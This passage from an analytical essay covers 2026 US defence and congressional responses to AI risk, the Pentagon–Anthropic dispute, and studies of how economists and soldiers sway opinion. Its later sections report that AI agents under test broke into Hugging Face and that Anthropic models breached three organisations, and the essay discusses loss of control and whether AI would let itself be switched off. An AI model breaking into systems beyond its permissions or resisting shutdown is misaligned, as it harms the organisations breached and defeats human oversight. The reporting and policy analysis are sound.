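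On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, tried to give the committee direction by sending the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, a list of questions for it. His office published the list in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked whether AI might start improving itself so fast that one country gained a permanent lead, and how the United States would detect secret Chinese data centres. Until recently few people outside the AI safety community discussed such questions. But Banks framed them all around competition with China, and did not ask what the Pentagon would do if an American system escaped control.

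Congress may go further in the act for 2027. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in Stanley's office, whose staff would run war games about AGI, plan for emergencies and assess whether the Pentagon should build its own AGI in a single secure project. Every general and admiral would take a course that included the difficulty of controlling AI. The amendment goes far beyond what section 1535 requires, but any member can offer one.

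The House passed its version of the act on 22 July. That version includes a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

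### What the Pentagon did in 2026

The committee left no trace, but the Pentagon adopted AI very quickly. On 9 January Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant agreement between offices, as the word is also used in government. But if he meant how well AI systems' goals match their users', he had decided one of the committee's main questions before it could meet.

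GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users by May and up to 2 million a week by late September. Before it existed, about 80,000 people in the department used AI, Stanley said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The Pentagon made using the platform mandatory, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, so the growth is weaker evidence of enthusiasm. By May the Pentagon had trained about 30,000 people, or one user in forty.

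Maven grew into a system that gathers intelligence and helps commanders choose targets, and the US military used it in the war with Iran. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut some targeting work from days to seconds. He was describing his own office's product to the legislators who fund it, and he gave no figures for mistakes.

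The spending plans were larger still. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Stanley wanted data centres big enough to train very large models on secret data. Most of this money depended on a special budget bill that had stalled by December, so the Pentagon may get much less than it requested.

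On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring drones and robots into every service. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the department will also create career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous warfare. If Stephen Rosen is right that new ways of fighting take hold when officers can win promotion through them, these career paths matter more than the command. Nobody has offered officers a similar path for work on preventing loss of control of AI.

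Hegseth credited "superintelligence" with helping to make precise weapons cheap, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI in general the day before, so Hegseth was not using the word in its usual sense. An officer who uses it now may only be referring to a drone that can steer itself.

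The command will not exist for about a year. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported plans to choose a commander by early January, but also doubts in Congress. Hegseth also started Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, the weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives the study's deadline as 28 January 2027, three days before the AGI committee's report is due. The Pentagon has named Meridian's leaders but has never publicly mentioned a meeting of the AGI committee.

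### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract to supply its models to the Pentagon but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

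Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked these measures while the case continued, finding it likely that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation that Hegseth had made under another law. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI.

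The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a supplier's chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a system will still work in the middle of a war. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. Existing policy would not have settled the dispute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Basumallik and colleagues explain that this can mean a person decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The deputy secretary can also waive the review process for an urgent military need.

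The Pentagon fought both of Anthropic's limits. Neither was about AGI, but they would have reduced some dangers, including that of a system with the wrong goals controlling weapons. The Pentagon then signed agreements with seven other companies, among them OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for secret work that includes planning operations, according to *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

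### When racing is rational

On 23 September, while AI companies' own leaders were calling for a slower pace, Stanley told a Washington audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He conceded that AI carries risks. His reasoning is respectable.

Suppose two countries are developing a powerful military AI, and each can be careful or fast. A fast country beats a careful one, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 20 points and the loser loses 20. Each fast programme also has some chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case both countries lose 100 points and whoever wins no longer matters. These figures are invented. The table gives one country's average score.

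| Chance of catastrophe from each fast programme | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +8 | −28 | −19 |
| 25% | 0 | −10 | −40 | −44 |

At 10%, each country does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both race and end up at −19, when they could have had 0 by both slowing down. Stanley is right that slowing down alone would be a mistake in this case, but a joint slowdown would help both countries if each could check that the other was keeping to it. Banks's question about detecting secret data centres is therefore as useful for an arms-control treaty as for a race.

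If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, a country should not race even against a fast rival, because it would rather lose to one reckless programme than add a second. The decision to race therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Congress gave the job of studying such risks to a committee with no budget, and Hegseth's memo was written on the assumption that racing was the right choice.

### Sceptics in the defence community

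Many defence specialists think the Pentagon is right to ignore AGI and concentrate on the AI it already has. Michael Horowitz, who wrote *The Diffusion of Military Power*, worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, he and Lauren Kahn argued that nobody knows when or whether AGI will come, and that a country that waits for it may lose to one that puts ordinary AI to good use, as they thought China was doing.

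This agrees with his earlier theory that a country gains from a new technology only if its armed forces can reorganise around it. An army that cannot share data between its offices will probably not get much out of AGI either. But the argument is about which country benefits from AI. It gives the Pentagon a reason not to commit its budget to AGI, and much less reason to skip a cheap study of what happens if AGI arrives early or escapes control.

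Adoption was far from certain when Horowitz and Kahn wrote. The Pentagon had moved its AI office from the senior leadership into the research department in 2025, which CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called a demotion. Doubters could fairly say that an organisation still struggling to use chatbots had more urgent problems than AGI. A year later, up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, which weakened this excuse.

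Some former Pentagon staff are more worried. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI policy, said the United States was in two AI races and called the one with China the race "we understand". He thought only a fool would dismiss warnings from the people building AGI.

Retired officers are also working on the most dangerous use of military AI, which is in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry a president's orders. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) runs a project on the subject, and the project's executive committee includes Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces; Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven; and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI. As with climate change, retired officers have spoken more freely than serving ones.

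### China, Britain and NATO

China's armed forces have discussed something close to advanced AI for nearly a decade. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese military writers who expected war to become so fast that people could no longer keep up with their machines. In 2019 the Chinese government stated that war was moving towards "intelligentised" forms. The army's newspaper has since printed essays on how AGI might change war. This discussion consists of mentions and some study, nearly all of it about how to win wars.

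Chinese specialists also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of their articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about unreliable systems, poor data and accidental escalation. Published articles may not reflect what generals say in private, especially since China censors its press, but these suggest that some Chinese officers may face some of the same problems as Hegseth and Banks.

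The British government acknowledged the danger early, promising in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 to take seriously the long-term risk from AGI whose goals do not match people's. That was the position of the government as a whole, but the Ministry of Defence's own AI strategy, published nine months later, was mostly about using AI well. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies loss of control, announced a partnership with the ministry's research laboratory. The partnership gives British defence scientists a regular way to learn about the problem, though a civilian department is in charge of the work.

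NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including one that requires people to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had adopted almost the same rule a year earlier. The rule is right for AGI too, but it works only if the system doesn't prevent people from switching it off, and researchers don't know how to guarantee this for very capable AI. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven.

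International efforts to limit military AI have weakened. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China did not.

### How far the armed forces have gone

The table sorts the American measures by type.

| Measure | Type | About AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's study, 2017 | Study | Yes, and reassuring |
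| Steering committee, due April 2026 | Study, with no public sign of a meeting | Yes |
| GenAI.mil and Maven | Adoption | No |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Adoption | No |
| Anthropic's limits on use | Risk reduction, which the Pentagon opposed | No |
| Standard tests for AI models, due June 2027 | Risk reduction, on Congress's orders | Not specifically |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Risk reduction | Not specifically |

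The American armed forces have barely reached the second step, study, on AGI itself. They have published no collective position on it. They have put enormous effort into AI, but none of that work visibly addresses the possibility of losing control of it.

Human control over nuclear weapons is the best example of the fifth step. In 2022 the Pentagon committed to keeping a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should make that decision. With this limit in place, an AI that escaped control would have one fewer way to cause a disaster. Like the locks that Kennedy ordered, the limit took no weapons away from the armed forces, and officers have their own reasons not to give a machine that authority.

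The tests that Congress ordered are a weaker example. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the tests will cover only systems with at least 500 users and will exclude those still in research, so a powerful experimental model used by twenty people could go untested. The Pentagon also has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems.

Most of this fits how armed forces treated nuclear weapons and earlier hazards. They want to spend heavily on AI that helps them fight, they accept tests that make it more dependable, and they resist limits that might help a rival. But they have shown less interest in study than that history would suggest. The Pentagon was paying for research on nuclear winter before Carl Sagan's paper appeared, but it has not announced the first meeting of a committee that the law requires. This is possibly because nuclear winter threatened war plans the Pentagon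 wanted to defend, while AGI still seems too distant to threaten anything it does.

Hegseth, Stanley, Rounds and Banks made nearly all of these decisions and demands, and all four hold civilian posts, which raises the question of whether they count as the military. Barry Posen's theory predicts this pattern, but the person who answered Fischer in 2022 expected the armed forces to recognise the danger and speak up. The seven serving officers on the committee could do so when it reports, by recommending a written policy on loss of control. If the Pentagon adopted that policy, it would be a collective position. Between them, the committee's members also control enough money and staff to open a permanent office without waiting for Congress.

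## Whether one profession's engagement moves the others

The person who answered Fischer in 2022 hoped that once economists and officers spoke up about AI, the rest of the elite would have to face it. Concern could pass from one profession to another in at least four ways. An editor might take AI seriously because economists do. A parliament might ask for an official forecast of job losses, which would require the lawyers and statisticians working on it to learn about AI. New funding might pay people in other fields to study AI. Or one profession might describe the problem in words that another can use, as retired officers did when they called climate change a "threat multiplier".

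Most of the relevant experiments test the first of these, borrowed authority, on the general public. A judge who knows several economists personally may respond to them differently. The public's response still matters, because politicians find it easier to act on a warning that voters believe.

### Economists as messengers

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared ordinary Americans' answers to 19 policy questions with those of 41 senior economists at leading universities. On average, the share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the two groups. For example, 93% of the economists but 23% of the public thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel standards for cars. The gap tended to be wider on questions where the economists agreed with each other.

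Sapienza and Zingales then tested whether people would change their minds if they knew what economists thought. On three questions, interviewers told one sample of about 1,000 households that nearly all economic experts agreed with the statement, and told a second sample nothing about the experts' views.

| Statement | Agreed without the experts' view | Agreed with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
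| A carbon tax is better than car standards | 23% | 26% | +3 points |
| The North American trade agreement was good for Americans | 46% | 51% | +5 points |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 42% | −13 points |

With samples of this size, a difference of three or four points could easily be due to chance, so the carbon tax may have had no effect at all. By far the largest change was in the wrong direction.

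People seemed to doubt the economists' unstated assumptions more than their expertise. Economists who prefer a carbon tax usually assume the government will give the money back. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who favoured car standards whether they would switch to the tax if the government promised to cut their other taxes, and only 17% said yes. Of the rest, 51% did not trust the government to keep its promise, while 14% distrusted experts. Economists who say AI could greatly raise living standards may meet the same doubt, because most people will benefit only if somebody shares the gains.

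Later research is slightly more favourable to economists. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans what economists thought about five issues and found small to moderate shifts in opinion. But opinions shifted more when they attributed the same consensus to ordinary people. Opinions also shifted less on symbolic issues than on technical ones. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* suggests this is because people defer to experts on how to do things but not on which things to do. They might take an economist's advice on how to trade efficiently with a foreign country, but not on whether to trade with it. The economists' statement of July 2026 contained a forecast, that AI might transform the economy, and a goal, that society should steer AI towards complementing people. On this evidence, the signatures should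 have done more to persuade people of the forecast than of the goal.

### Soldiers as messengers

Soldiers may be better than economists at persuading the people who are hardest to persuade. For *A call to arms for climate change?* (2021), Motta, Ralston and Spindel asked about 1,700 American adults in May 2019 to read one of five short articles. Four were invented opinion pieces about climate change. Each was attributed to either a climate scientist or a soldier with ten years in the Army, and discussed either environmental damage or national security. The fifth, for comparison, was about the history of baseball.

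Among the most conservative participants, an estimated 16% of those who read the baseball article believed that people were causing climate change, compared with 38% of those who read the soldier's piece on national security. The share who thought climate change was very dangerous was also higher, at 31% compared with 19%, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. None of the articles made conservatives more willing to support policies such as limits on power plant emissions, but Motta and colleagues note that the articles did not propose any policy. They also accept that they may have overestimated the effects, because people answered immediately after reading and had not heard opposing arguments.

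Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, got a similar result with military leaders instead of an ordinary soldier. Their 1,850 participants read an appeal for action on climate change attributed to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no source. The appeal from military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, but no more likely to support laws promoting renewable energy. When climate scientists warned about national security, people became less convinced that the climate was changing.

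Republican leaders had a wider effect on their own voters. Republicans who read their appeal about the environment became more convinced of the danger and more willing to support the laws, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. The same appeal from Democratic leaders made Republicans more likely to call climate change a hoax. Bolsen and colleagues ran 56 comparisons on the full sample, of which about three would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. At least nine passed, so chance probably can't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of the individual results.

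If these findings apply to AI, a general who spoke about AGI would probably persuade people that it threatened national security. Believing that climate change threatens national security gives people a reason to support cutting emissions, but someone who believes this about AGI may want the United States to build it before China does. The general could therefore make a joint slowdown less popular.

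### When experts agree

Messages about scientific consensus have been tested more thoroughly than the influence of economists or soldiers. The largest recent study, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), had 10,527 participants. On average, they thought that about 85% of climate scientists agreed that people were changing the climate. Some of them then read that the true figure was 97%.

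The message worked well at correcting readers' estimates of what scientists thought. The average reader afterwards gave a higher figure than about 68% of people who had not read it. But the average reader's own belief in climate change was stronger than that of only 52 to 54% of the comparison group, and worry increased even less. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Two earlier reviews of such experiments also found that people readily corrected their estimates but hardly changed their own beliefs.

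Nobody could honestly send a message like this about AI, because AI researchers remain divided over the danger. A campaigner could cite the many who think extinction is a serious possibility, but a reader could fairly reply that others don't.

### From July to December 2026

Economists released "We Must Act Now" on 13 July 2026, and politicians did a great deal about AI over the following five months. The table lists the main events and the reasons people gave for them at the time.

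| Date | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Economists' statement | AI may transform the economy within ten years |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Attack by OpenAI's agents |
| Same week | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence | AI leaders' own admissions |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | Dangers of the technology |
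| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | Companies can police themselves |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" | Attack by OpenAI's agents |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | Keeping America's lead |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress | Many issues, including data centres |

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken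 into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

People inside the companies then raised the alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was resigning because the two companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety. Four days later Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

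The White House responded with an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration issued an executive order the same day and that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

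Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which makes the danger harder to discuss. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the older sense, but an official who follows Trump's usage would think he wants to ban all AI.

The Super Intelligence Force comes closest to the fourth step of engagement, which means committing money and staff. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, a civilian who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon. None of these four is a professional economist or a serving officer. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and industry, among others. He said its purpose was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", so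 it could grow very large without reducing any danger.

### What politicians cited

In a letter to Altman, Hawley asked about the Hugging Face attack and "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, cited the same attack when he asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that lawmakers also appeared to be responding to Coxon, who had announced his resignation two days earlier. Sanders argued for a ban because company leaders had said they did not fully understand the technology and were losing control of it.

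The attack also dominated the Senate hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that AI agents now often work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on other AI systems to do it. He asked for more public disclosure of such incidents, and several senators agreed. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

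None of the politicians in these news reports cited the economists' statement or a military officer. This is partly because the hearing was about hacking, and one about jobs might well have quoted economists. But the proposals before Congress by December were mostly about controlling AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for AI systems. Economists had named only job loss as a risk in their statement, so they are unlikely to be the main source of these ideas.

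Hawley's approach shows how a new description can help a politician act. He wants to treat an AI agent as a product, so that a company that designs one recklessly has to pay for the damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he declined to say whether AI threatened humanity's existence, because he did not know. He can argue for product liability without settling that question. The idea came from law, though, not from economics or the military. Lawyers outside Congress had similar ideas. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, not for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

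Hawley was less impressed by the company leaders. He noticed that some of the executives who warned that their own products might be catastrophic also wanted an exemption from competition law and a role in writing the rules, and he rejected both requests. People usually give extra weight to a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests, but they stop doing so once they think of a selfish motive for it.

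The law firm CMS's note about "We Must Act Now" is one clear case of a profession responding to economists, although the note was partly marketing. Politicians who asked for analysis were mostly telling a profession to pay attention, rather than responding to one. In section 1535, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI, but the Pentagon has shown little interest in doing so.

### Voters and campaign money

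Voters gave politicians another reason to act. In September, 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". On election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both polls surveyed the public, so they don't measure what legislators or officials privately believe.

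Much of the anger was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that opposition to them helped decide several important races. In Texas and Ohio, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about them to defeat Republican incumbents. Many towns and counties also voted to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to planning rules.

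Voters and economists both put pressure on politicians in 2026, but they asked for different things. A person can vote against a data centre because of its electricity use without having any opinion about AGI. Economists did not lead voters to oppose data centres. Jason Furman, who had signed the July statement, called the backlash a distraction because companies will build data centres somewhere if AI is profitable, according to the Russian news agency Prime's account of a Bloomberg interview.

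Money also entered politics without the involvement of economists or officers. Public First, which supports stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and is supported by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Its higher win rate means little because many of its candidates ran in safe seats.

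The contested races are inconclusive. Leading the Future spent $8 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First had spent $15 million to help him. In November the South Carolina Republican Darline Graham lost despite millions of dollars from Leading the Future's allies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI campaign groups had lost. That is hard to reconcile with the 41 wins out of 48 unless many of the winners were Democrats or the two counts cover different races.

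Democrats also benefited from a strong national swing, so it is hard to say how much AI mattered in any one race. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes members of Congress who saw the result as a mandate to restrain technology companies. Politicians who believe that voters want AI regulation may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

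### Where concern has not become policy

President Trump was the most important person to resist the warnings about AI. In late September, while the heads of AI companies were urging caution, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, both September). He had heard warnings from the people who build the technology, and he still treated AI mainly as a contest with China and a source of support for the stock market.

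Borrowing experts' authority can fail in this way even when the listener accepts that they know their subject. Trump could agree with Amodei about the danger and still disagree about what to do if he thought losing to China would be worse. The experiments on climate change suggest that Republican voters would listen to a Republican who disagreed with Trump, such as Hawley, but they would also be hearing the opposite from Trump.

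Congress has a long record of discussing technology without regulating it. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but Congress did little in response. By December 2026 lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI companies, told AP she was more hopeful than a year earlier. She credited an engaged public and the states that had passed their own laws, and did not mention economists or the military.

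### Why the order of events cannot settle the cause

Politicians mostly cited attacks, company insiders and voters, and these explain their actions better than anything economists or officers said. But the timing makes it impossible to measure how much each contributed, so these months do not show that the economists failed. The economists published their statement on the last day of the Hugging Face attack, three days before the public knew about it. Any rise in political interest after the statement also came after the attack. The rush to sign, which Axios reported on 15 July, is an exception because the public did not yet know about the attack.

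The reasons politicians give also don't always match what persuaded them. A senator who has worried about AI for months may wait for a dramatic event before saying anything, because voters will remember a break-in by rogue agents but not a list of economists. The economists could have made that senator more receptive without getting credit, or the senator might never have heard of them.

People also need someone to explain what an incident means. Without years of warnings about loss of control, many people would have seen the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure. Those warnings came mostly from AI researchers, not from economists or the armed forces. If the attack had happened in 2022, when hardly anyone in Congress discussed loss of control, senators might not have held a hearing called "Rogue AI".

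Better evidence would come from cases where these causes did not occur together. Researchers could compare legislatures in countries where the attack was equally well known but press coverage of the economists' statement differed widely. They could also look for bills and speeches that staff drafted before 16 July, too early for the attack to have influenced them. In the United States, Congress's first hearings on AI and jobs after the statement will be a fairer test of economists' influence than a hearing on hacking. If the members who call those hearings cite a factory closure or an opinion poll and never mention the economists, the prediction will have failed on the subject where economists have the most authority.
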